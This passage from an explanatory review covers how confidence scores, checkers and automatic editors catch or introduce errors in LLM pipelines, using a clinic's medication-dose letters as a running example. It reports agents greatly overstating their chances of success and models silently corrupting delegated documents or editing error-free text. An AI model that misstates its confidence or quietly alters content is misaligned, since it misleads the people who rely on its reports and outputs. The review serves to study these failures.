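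Such rejections are harmful. Compared with a correct memory, a distorted one raised the rate of wrong answers by 84 to 93 percentage points, and having no memory raised it by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that depended on the memory. If the clinic's gate rejects a stored dose of apixaban and deletes the entry, the next doctor could be unaware that the patient takes a blood thinner.

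## What a confidence score tells you, for one answer and for many steps

Checking every claim against its source takes time and money, and a pipeline may no longer have the source. A confidence score, a number meant to estimate how likely an output is to be correct, could help decide which claims to check first. If the clinic's extraction model gave "apixaban 5 mg" a score of 0.55 and most other entries 0.99, a nurse with time to check only a few entries would start with the apixaban. That works only if wrong entries tend to get lower scores than right ones.

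### Where the number comes from

The simplest confidence score is the token probability, the probability the model gave to the words it chose. If "5 mg" had a probability of 0.55 and "2.5 mg" had 0.40, the dose was close to a toss-up. But these probabilities also depend on wording. A model may split its probability between "twice daily" and "two times a day" although both are right, and a longer answer gets a lower total probability because it contains more word choices. Developers can avoid some of these problems by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true, and using the probability of the word "True" as the score.

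Many commercial models do not expose their token probabilities. Developers can still ask such a model to state its confidence as a number, which takes very little extra computation. Lin and colleagues report that these numbers tend to be high and round, and that they change with the wording of the request.

A third option is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree, as SelfCheckGPT does. A plain text comparison would treat "2.5 mg" and "two and a half milligrams" as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by measuring how much the answers differ in meaning. The method puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If group i holds a share pᵢ of the answers, then

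semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose the clinic's extraction model reads the transcript ten times. Six answers give 2.5 mg in various wordings, three give 5 mg and one gives 10 mg. The three groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, for a semantic entropy of 0.90. If all ten answers gave 2.5 mg, the semantic entropy would be 0, however they were worded. If no two of those answers were worded the same way, entropy calculated on the exact wording would be 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

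The method requires ten runs instead of one, and it is harder to apply to actions than to sentences, because two database queries that look different can return the same result and the same query can return different results on different days. Farquhar and colleagues also designed it for only one kind of hallucination, which they call confabulation, where a false answer is arbitrary and another attempt might well produce a different one.

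Finally, researchers can examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Using questions with known answers, they train a small classifier, called a probe, on these activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. A probe needs little enough computation to run at every step, but customers of closed models cannot see the activations. In their review, Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions also works on the actions of an agent that uses tools.

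### A calibrated score can be useless

Researchers usually judge scores with three measures. Calibration error compares scores with accuracy. It sorts the outputs into groups with similar scores, takes the gap between the average score and the share of correct outputs in each group, and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (share of outputs in the group) × |average score − accuracy|

The Brier score is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every correct output scores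 higher than every wrong one.

In the earlier batch of 1,000 doses, 20 are wrong. One system might give every dose a score of 0.98. Another might give 0.6 to 100 doses, including 16 of the wrong ones, and 0.7 to the other 900.

| | 0.98 for every dose | 0.6 or 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.29 |
| Brier score | 0.020 | 0.102 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Wrong doses found by checking the 100 lowest scores | 2 on average | 16 |

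The constant score is perfectly calibrated, since 98% of the doses are correct, but it doesn't help a nurse decide which doses to check first. The other system scores much worse on calibration error and the Brier score, yet it leads the nurse to 16 of the 20 errors.

Its calibration is also easy to fix. Of the doses that scored 0.6, 84% are correct, and of those that scored 0.7, 99.6% are. Replacing the scores with these figures brings the calibration error to 0 and the Brier score to 0.017, without changing how the doses rank. No such replacement can improve the constant score. The fix requires a sample of checked doses from the same kind of visit. The threshold for review still depends on how much work a review takes and how much harm a missed error does.

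### How well current models rate their own answers

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. Some questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would expect a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than older models from the same company.

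The paper stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration are different abilities, because its Brier score matches the best-calibrated model's to three decimal places, and the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than someone would by guessing and admitting it, which is stronger evidence.

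Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on work closer to a real pipeline. Each model answered 41 financial questions three times from a folder of documents, which held either only the relevant files or many irrelevant ones as well. These are the answers to which two of the models gave a confidence of 90 or more out of 100:

| Model | Files in the folder | Answers at 90 or above | Average stated confidence | Correct |
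|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Relevant only | 123 | 98.5 | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | All | 118 | 98.4 | 81.4% |
| Fable 5 | Relevant only | 97 | 94.5 | 94.8% |
| Fable 5 | All | 81 | 93.5 | 88.9% |

GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly the same score to every answer, so its scores were of little use for finding errors. When given only the relevant files, it scored all 123 of its answers at 90 or above. Subtracting 16 points from each score would correct the average but wouldn't show which 21 answers were wrong. Fable 5 spread its scores more widely, and only 65% of the 20 answers it scored between 80 and 89 were correct.

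The test is small, and the true gaps may be narrower. The grading program marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Across the six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of 80 or more. After a provisional regrading, that share fell to about half.

Scores can also be badly calibrated and still useful. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, then had it try to settle them. On the 87 problems in the main analysis, it predicted a 62% chance of success on average but solved only nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by predicting 50% for every problem.

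Even so, the AUROC was 0.714. The 17 problems with predictions of 75% or more included four of the nine that the model solved, while 17 problems picked at random would include about two. Nine successes are too few to measure this precisely, and some of the problems had related proofs. But a mathematician with limited computing time would have done better to start with the problems that had the highest predictions than to pick problems at random.

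### The error that looks certain

Scores based on agreement rely on a model's wrong answers varying. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it gave the correct answer every time.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to every trivia or science question that a model got wrong. They separated the errors that appeared in all 15 answers from the errors that varied, and tested how well different scores distinguished each kind from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two sets of questions.

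| Score | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, combined with a probe of a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

When errors vary, semantic entropy is the best of the methods that need no training, but it is no better than chance when they don't. The probes do better than semantic entropy when errors don't vary, although the researchers trained and tested the probes behind these figures on the same set of questions. The probes did worse on a new set.

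Better models may not solve the problem. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts but about as many that repeated, so checking whether answers agree would miss a larger share of their errors. Kalai and colleagues tested withholding an answer when two attempts disagree, but this also lets through any error that both attempts share.

For the combined probe, the researchers fed the first model's answer to a second model and read the second model's activations. This helps because the two models often repeat different errors. Of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B always repeated, Llama 3.1 70B also repeated only 9.6% every time. Kim, Garg and colleagues found much more overlap, but their models chose from a short list of options, whereas Qwen and Llama wrote free answers, which can be wrong in many more ways. Tan and colleagues ran their detectors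 on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading ones.

In a pipeline, a wrong input can also make an error look certain. The clinic's last model reads "5 mg" in the summary and will write "5 mg" in every sample of the letter. Its score would reflect how clearly the summary states the dose, not whether the summary is right. Repeated sampling could be more informative at the extraction step, where the model still has the transcript.

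### Why the scores of single steps do not multiply

A pipeline of 20 steps, each right 95% of the time, will be right about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰) if the steps fail independently and no later step repairs an earlier mistake.

Lin and colleagues use two steps and a coin to show how far off it can be. Each step succeeds half the time, so a constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for both, and multiplying the scores gives 0.25. Suppose both steps succeed when the coin lands heads. They then succeed together half the time. Now suppose that one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails. They never succeed together, but the scores are still calibrated and the product is still 0.25. In general, for two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes,

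P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With both rates at 0.5, this gives 0.5 when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1.

If each of 20 steps fails 5% of the time, the pipeline can succeed in anywhere from 0% to 95% of runs, depending on how the failures overlap. It succeeds 95% of the time if all the failures fall in the same 5% of runs. If no two failures fall in the same run, every run contains a failure (20 × 5% = 100%) and the pipeline never succeeds. The 36% figure assumes that the steps fail independently.

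Multiplying the numbers for each step gives the exact chance that all the steps succeed if each number is the chance that its step succeeds *given that every earlier step has succeeded*. A developer can estimate these chances only from records of whole runs, and the later steps are the hardest to estimate because fewer runs reach them without an error.

Failures seem to cluster in practice. Lin and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B play ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks, and counted a step as wrong if it took the agent further from its goal. If failures were independent, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps would give the share of runs with no wrong step by that point. The product is 49%, but the actual share was 62%. Over all 50 steps, the product is 14% and the actual share was 27%.

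Overconfidence at each step can instead make the product of the scores too high. If a model's confidence score is 95% at each of four steps but its answers are right 80% of the time, the gap at each step is 15 points. For the whole chain, the scores multiply to 81% and the true rates to 41%, a gap of 40 points. Lin and colleagues found this pattern in chains of four separate questions, where the calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the chain.

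### Asking an agent whether it will succeed

A developer can ask for one estimate of whether the whole task will succeed instead of multiplying scores. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues did this for 100 programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). One agent wrote a fix, and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run it.

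| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | AUROC, before the work | AUROC, after the work | AUROC, after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. Seeing the finished fix didn't help them tell good work from bad. Their estimates from before the work ranked the tasks slightly better, though the differences are small enough to be chance. A plausible fix may distract from what made the task hard. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because the solution depended on a technical name it could not look up. After seeing a tidy fix, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the fix failed.

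Estimates made during the work were no better at predicting success. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% at the one-quarter mark to 17% at the three-quarter mark, but it fell slightly more in the runs that went on to succeed. Agreement between the models was not a reliable sign that they were right, either. Before the work, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

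Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at more than twice the cost. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad fixes by about the same amount, so a standard correction to all the estimates would have improved calibration more at no extra cost. For Claude and Gemini, the estimates fell more for bad fixes than for good ones, which helps distinguish the two, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure of this difference.

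Lin and colleagues set a lower bar, asking whether an agent's stated confidence predicts success better than the step number does. They tested four models. Two answered research questions in up to six steps, and two played ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. At every step, the agent stated the chance that the whole run would succeed. The rival was a simple formula, fitted to other runs, that knew only how many steps had passed. The results for three of the models were:

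| Model and task | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, step number | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, game | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, game | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference in ranking was too small to be conclusive. The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did rank its runs better than the step number did. For Gemini, the step number was no better than chance because most runs ended within about three steps. But Gemini's calibration error was 0.248, twice that of Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions.

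In the game, the step number is a strong competing predictor because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue until the limit. Comparing calibration errors is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the formula was fitted to past results and their stated scores were not. Recalibrating the stated scores removed most of that disadvantage but could not make them rank successful runs above failed ones. Llama-3.1-8B tended to state higher confidence in runs that failed (AUROC 0.293). After recalibration, its calibration error was below 0.001 and its AUROC was 0.498, so its scores were well calibrated but, like a constant score, useless for telling which runs would succeed.

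The estimates also changed during a run, which a single average does not show. Qwen3.5-9B's estimates were about 12 points too low in the first ten steps and 42 points too high in the last ten. In runs that contained an error, the first error came about a third of the way through, and the model's stated confidence in its action at that step averaged 86%. Only 10% of those runs succeeded. An operator who relied on the score would have had no warning when the error occurred and would have been falsely reassured near the end.

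### Training a better score

A developer can improve the score without retraining the agent. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) record the token probabilities from a whole run and summarise them in 48 numbers, such as how much the probabilities vary within a step and how they shift between steps. A logistic regression then turns these numbers into a probability of success.

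| Questions | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, trained | AUROC, stated | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

Calibration error falls most on the hardest questions, but ranking improves least on them. A formula that captured little more than the agent's low success rate on these questions could produce much of that fall in error.

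The formula also depends on the task. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on a different set of exam questions and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error was 0.504 instead of 0.031. A formula trained on seven sets of questions worked better on a new task. On GAIA, a test of general assistants that was not among the seven, its calibration error was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a formula trained on GAIA itself, although its AUROC was lower (0.647 against 0.686). To use such a score, a clinic would probably need a few hundred checked runs of its own and a model that provides token probabilities.

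Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the agent itself, a version of Qwen2.5-7B playing ALFWorld. At each step the agent stated a probability c that the run would succeed. Once the run had ended, training rewarded each of these statements with

1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is highest when c equals p, so the agent gains nothing by overstating or understating its chances.

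Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. As Hathidara points out, much of this drop came from the agents learning that success is rare. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs last longer. The average stated confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so by this measure some of them were hardly better than an agent that always gave the same number.

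The first three steps of each run show a clearer gain. Among the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, compared with a success rate of about 20% across all runs. AUROC for the early steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The training did not make the agent better at the game.

The agent had learned to recognise hard tasks. When it tried the same task several times, its confidence was no better than before at separating successful attempts from failed ones. In a second text game, TextWorld, it did improve at this in the first few steps. In the clinic, a score like this might pick out long visits with many medicines, where errors are more common, without showing which letters had the wrong dose.

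### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods give a set of possible answers instead of a score, and guarantee how often the set contains the right one. The clinic could build such sets for its doses as follows:

1. Take 99 past visits for which somebody has confirmed the dose, and have the model assign a probability to every possible dose.
2. Note the probability it gave to the correct dose in each visit, and sort these 99 numbers from highest to lowest.
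3. For a guarantee of 90%, take the 90th number, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose it is 0.2.
4. At each new visit, keep every dose with a probability of at least 0.2.

If the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to 5 mg, 0.40 to 2.5 mg and 0.05 to 10 mg, the set contains 5 mg and 2.5 mg, so someone at the clinic has to check the transcript. Over many visits, at least 90% of the sets will contain the correct dose. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce larger sets. For long texts, Lin and colleagues describe versions that remove doubtful claims until the remaining text meets the target.

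The guarantee holds on average across visits. The sets could contain the correct dose for 95% of patients on the usual dose and only 60% of those on a reduced dose, and still meet the target if reduced doses are rare. The past and new visits must also be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the visits is equally likely. A new speech model or a different group of patients can break this condition.

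The steps of a single run also violate exchangeability. Each step depends on the output of earlier steps, so one wrong decision can lead the agent into situations that the past cases hardly cover. Whether a step was correct may also depend on what happens later. Researchers have extended conformal methods to data that drift over time or depart from exchangeability by a limited amount, but Lin and colleagues conclude that the standard methods do not directly cover runs in which every step depends on the whole history.

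Even if the 95% guarantee held at each of 20 steps, there would be no guarantee for the whole run. The 5% of misses at each step could fall in different runs and add up to 100%, as in the example above. Guaranteeing 95% for the run in this way would require 99.75% at each step, and the sets might then be too large to be useful.

The clinic can avoid the problem by treating each visit as one case and calibrating on finished letters that someone has compared with the transcript. Visits by different patients are much closer to exchangeable than the steps within one visit. The guarantee then applies to the letter as a whole, so it can't show which step doubled the dose.

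## What happens when a checker edits the text

A checker may find an error without having the information to correct it. A search of a legal database shows that *Varghese* does not exist, but not which real case, if any, would support the argument. In the clinic, the transcript includes the right dose of apixaban, so a checker can replace 5 mg with 2.5 mg. But the transcript doesn't mention atrial fibrillation, so the checker could only delete that diagnosis or guess another.

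### When editing reduces errors

Five numbers decide whether automatic edits remove more errors than they add:

- π, the share of claims that are wrong
- r, the checker's recall
- q, the chance that editing a wrong claim makes it right
- f, the false-alarm rate
- b, the chance that editing a correct claim makes it wrong

Of all the claims, a share πr are wrong and caught, and editing puts a fraction q of those right. A share (1 − π)f are correct but marked as wrong, and editing spoils a fraction b of those. Editing therefore reduces the number of errors only if

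πrq > (1 − π)fb

Solving for π gives the error rate that the text must exceed before editing helps:

π > fb / (rq + fb)

The checker in the earlier batch of 1,000 doses had a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. That example assumed that every edit to a wrong dose fixed it and every edit to a correct dose spoiled it, so q and b were both 1. The break-even error rate is then 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%. Only 2% of the doses were wrong, which is why editing raised the number of errors from 20 to 53. Other values of q and b change the result considerably:

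| Wrong doses that an edit fixes (q) | Correct doses that an edit spoils (b) | Break-even error rate | Wrong doses after editing (20 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5.9% | 53 |
| 50% | 100% | 11.1% | 61 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.6% | 9 |
| 50% | 10% | 1.2% | 17 |

A low b is realistic for ordinary prose, where an unnecessary edit may only change "twice daily" to "two times a day", but almost any change to a correct dose is harmful.

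An operator who doesn't know the error rate can use the checker's precision p instead, because the condition is equivalent to pq > (1 − p)b. If q and b are equal, the condition requires more than half of the checker's marks to fall on real errors, but only a quarter did in the batch of doses.

The condition treats all errors as equally serious. A system that corrects ten misspelled names and doubles one dose would pass it.

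### Finding an error is easier than repairing it

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fix their own answers and how often they make them worse. They tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on questions in mathematics, science and common sense. Each model reasoned one step at a time and then judged its own answer. If it rejected the answer, it identified the first faulty step and resumed reasoning from the step before it. Then it judged the new answer the same way.

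The models corrected 10.8% of the answers that started wrong (rq) and spoiled 3.9% of those that started right (fb). These percentages have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other does not give the net gain. The models break even when the initial error rate is 0.039/0.147, or about 27%, and roughly 49% of the initial answers were wrong. Out of every 1,000 answers, the models fixed about 53 and spoiled about 20, which agrees with the reported gain of 3.3 percentage points. If only 2% of the answers had started wrong, the models would have fixed about two per 1,000 and spoiled about 38 at the same rates.

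The repair step was the weak point. At the first check, the models rejected 55% of the wrong answers and 11% of the right ones. Only rejected answers could change, so about one in five of the rejected wrong answers ended up right (10.8/55), and about one in three of the rejected right answers ended up wrong (3.9/11).

With each round of checking, the models became worse at recognising right answers. An answer leaves the process once a model accepts it, so the right answers that remain are ones the model has already doubted.

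Samanta and colleagues also ran the test with perfect detection, telling the models which answers were wrong but not where the mistake was. Right answers could not be changed, and accuracy rose by 15 to 31 points. This setup favors the models because they could try up to ten times and stopped as soon as they were right, which can happen by luck on a multiple-choice question.

When making a repair, a model that restarted before its first error was 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer as one that restarted after it. This fits the Boeing example, where correcting the cost figure in the finished report would leave the false 8.3% rise in place.

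The gains varied widely between models. The six Llama and Qwen models gained between 0.4 and 2.4 points, while OpenAI's two open models, which judged their own answers much more reliably, each gained more than 10. The larger OpenAI model gained 22 points when the researchers improved the checking questions and passed the checker's reasons to the repair step. None of the eight is a leading model, so current leading models may fix more errors and introduce fewer.

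Outside evidence seems to make self-correction safer. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan et al., 2025) tested a method called Reflexion on several older models, with and without external tools such as web search. Without tools, Reflexion lowered average accuracy on five of six sets of questions, by 10 to 19 points. With tools, it raised accuracy on all six, by 2 to 8 points. But Reflexion's designers intended it to use tools, and another method, Self-Refine, raised accuracy on the same six sets without any, so the comparison shows only that Reflexion needs outside feedback.

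A model can make a text worse even when it is told exactly where the errors are. *Rewrite, Then Veto* (Fonseca Cacho, 2026) tested this on scanned newspapers and books from the 17th to the 20th century, in which software had misread some of the characters. Fonseca Cacho gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, the exact position of every error and asked it for a replacement for each. The character error rate doubled, from 2.75% to 5.62%.

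The model received 13,167 marked passages. It returned 4,677 of them unchanged, and the system discarded another 5,229 replies as too long or badly formatted. Of the 3,261 real changes, only 331 matched the correct text. In 970 others, the model repeated the misread passage and added some of the words that followed it, so those words appeared twice. A larger model or a different prompt might avoid that mistake, but in this test q was very low even though the location of every error was known.

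### Correcting text that has nothing wrong with it

A model told to correct a text tends to find something to change. In *CLFEC*, Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Chinese professional writing about current affairs, finance, law and medicine. They planted language errors, factual errors or both in some paragraphs and left the rest clean. The table shows the results for GLM-4.7, which could search for evidence and corrected both kinds of error in one pass.

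| Errors in the paragraphs | Errors per 100 characters | Edits per 100 characters | Precision of the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and factual | 0.72 | 0.72 | 72.1% |
| Language only | 0.47 | 0.64 | 64.2% |
| Factual only | 0.33 | 0.68 | 52.6% |
| None | 0 | 0.43 | 0% |

The number of edits fell much more slowly than the number of errors. GLM-4.7 made around two edits in a clean paragraph of about 466 characters, the average length across the whole dataset. When it worked as an agent that planned and checked each change, it made fewer than one. DeepSeek-V3.2, correcting language and facts in two separate passes, made more than five.

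Many of these edits were probably harmless. The models often gave "more formal" or "more standard" wording as the reason for them. The scoring also counts an edit as wrong unless it matches the reference exactly, so it penalises some valid corrections.

Precision could be even lower on real text. Kai and colleagues ran three commercial proofreading products on published professional writing and had people check the results. On average, each product found about four real errors per 10,000 characters, while the test had 49 planted errors per 10,000. The products miss some errors, and an unedited draft would contain more than a published text, but a checker that runs on every document will process many error-free paragraphs.

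A second pass made over-correction worse. When GLM-4.7 corrected the language first and the facts afterwards, its precision fell from 63% to 49%, while recall stayed at 69%. The second pass starts with cleaner text, so more of the possible edits are unnecessary. The first pass can also change the wording so much that the second can't match its correction to the right place.

An edit can also make a false claim harder to spot. One medical paragraph gave a misspelled diagnosis of urethritis, although the symptoms pointed to vaginitis. Models often corrected the spelling but left the diagnosis, removing an error that might have made a reader look at the word again.

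### What repeated editing does to a document

A checker that returns a whole corrected document can damage passages that needed no correction. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) describes the largest test of such damage, DELEGATE-52. The test uses 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation.

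Every editing task in the test is reversible. In one, the model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. The model receives each instruction in a new session. A model that made no mistakes would return the original document, so the researchers needed no reference answers. They ran ten round trips in a row, for a total of 20 edits.

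For each field, the researchers wrote a program that extracts the content of a document and compares it with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score, and the tips 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, while writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams has no effect. These are the average scores out of 100 for six of the 19 models:

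| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 models was about half. A short test can be misleading, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

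Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98 after 20 edits. Laban and colleagues consider a model with that score ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in only 11 of the 52 fields.

About 80% of the damage came from a few round trips in which the score dropped by 10 points or more, while many others left the document almost intact. Even with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38% of the runs had at least one such drop. Someone who found one edit clean would therefore learn little about the next. Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the leading ones mostly corrupted it, which is harder to notice because every entry is still there.

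Long documents degraded more. GPT-5.4 ended with a score of 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Its score also kept falling in longer runs, dropping below 60 after 100 edits. Four GPT models had final scores 6 points lower on average when they were given tools for running code and editing files. They often wrote out whole files instead of making small changes.

A general-purpose check would have missed much of the damage. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to compare documents, its ratings explained at most a quarter of the variation in the specialised programs' scores. A program that compares every drug and dose before and after an edit would protect the clinic better than asking a model whether the two versions agree.

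The study drew enough attention that Microsoft, where its authors work, published a clarification. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test with little human intervention and a simplified set of tools. The benchmark does not measure user satisfaction or task success. Microsoft Research says commercial systems can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools, but gives no figures. Newer models have probably also improved, since the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

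DELEGATE-52 measures edits that a user requested, most of which reorganise the whole document, so it does not show how often a checker would fix or spoil claims. Its 25% should therefore not be used as fb in the editing condition. It does show that a model can follow an instruction and silently change something else, as a checker might. That risk is greatest when a checker rewrites the whole letter to correct one dose. If the checker returns only "replace 5 mg with 2.5 mg" and a program makes the replacement, the checker cannot alter the rest of the letter.

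### Vetoing single edits

Fonseca Cacho found a way to keep the useful part of a full rewrite and discard much of the damage. A model rewrites the whole passage, and a program compares it with the original character by character, listing each difference as a separate edit. A second, much smaller model then estimates the chance that each edit is an improvement. If the estimate is below about 50%, the program restores the original characters. The result can therefore contain only text from the original or the rewrite.

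The veto lowered the error rate for all five rewriting models in the first test. Fonseca Cacho then applied it, without retraining, to the published results of a competition. The table shows one of the five models and two of the competition entries:

| Source of the rewrite | Character errors without the veto | Character errors with the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.49% | 1.06% |
| BLOCR, a competition entry | 1.06% | 0.96% |
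| The winning entry | 0.50% | 0.65% |

Without correction, the error rate was 2.26%. For Qwen2.5-72B, the veto also increased the difference between the share of passages improved and the share damaged, from 61% to 84%.

The winner's results got worse because the veto sometimes rejects correct edits. It had learned from less accurate models, and rejecting their edits was often right. Most of the winner's edits were correct, so most of the edits the veto rejected were correct too. The veto also raised the error rate on a set of French newspapers for four of the five models. The veto needs tuning for each editor, and it can't supply a correction that the editor missed.

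In the clinic, a program could do part of this work with a fixed rule, such as reversing every change outside the dose if the checker has marked only the dose. Fonseca Cacho tested a version of this rule using the true positions of the errors. Keeping only the edits that touched a real error lowered Qwen3-8B's error rate from 2.47% to 2.29%, although the same model had done badly when it had to replace each error separately.

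### Repairs that start from evidence

Editing works better when the editor has evidence for the replacement. In Kai and colleagues' test, adding search raised GLM-4.7's F1 for correcting factual errors from 30% to 63%, and Kimi-K2.5's from 23% to 61%. The planted errors included wrong dates and outdated regulations, which a model is unlikely to correct from memory.

An editor can change what a text is about even when it has evidence. Huang reports a comparison of two editors, RARR and EFEC, that received the same drafts and retrieved evidence. RARR is designed to revise unsupported claims while keeping the author's meaning. On answers to factual questions, EFEC raised the support score by 12.9 points and RARR by 8.0, but RARR preserved the original intent in 90% of cases and EFEC in only 16%. The support score doesn't measure whether the intent is preserved, so it would also rise if an editor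 replaced the letter's sentence about apixaban with the patient's date of birth.

One way to limit such changes is to have one model identify the errors and another fix only those. *Diagnose, Then Repair* (Wang and Wu, 2026) tested this on translations of Amazon's shop texts. Claude Opus 4.5 listed each error with its exact position, its severity and a suggested fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then made the smallest changes that would fix these errors and recorded which error each change addressed. The table gives scores from COMET, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference version.

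| Method | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 86.4 | 87.8 |
| Separate diagnosis and repair, no examples | 86.6 | 88.9 |
| Separate diagnosis and repair, with similar past translations | 89.9 | 90.8 |
| One model for both, with similar past translations | 89.4 | 88.7 |

Most of the improvement came from the past translations, which showed the models the right terms. The benefit of separating diagnosis from repair is less clear, because scores were higher in German, Chinese and Spanish but slightly lower in French, Italian and Japanese.

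A second round of repair on the German texts lowered the score for five of the seven models tested as second editors, which fits the over-correction in Chinese. The diagnoses agreed well with those of human annotators, but Wang and Wu used automatic scores to compare the edited translations, and these do not show how many correct phrases the edits spoiled. Their record of changes is useful whatever the scores, because a later reader can look up what changed and why.

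### Re-checked edits in clinical notes

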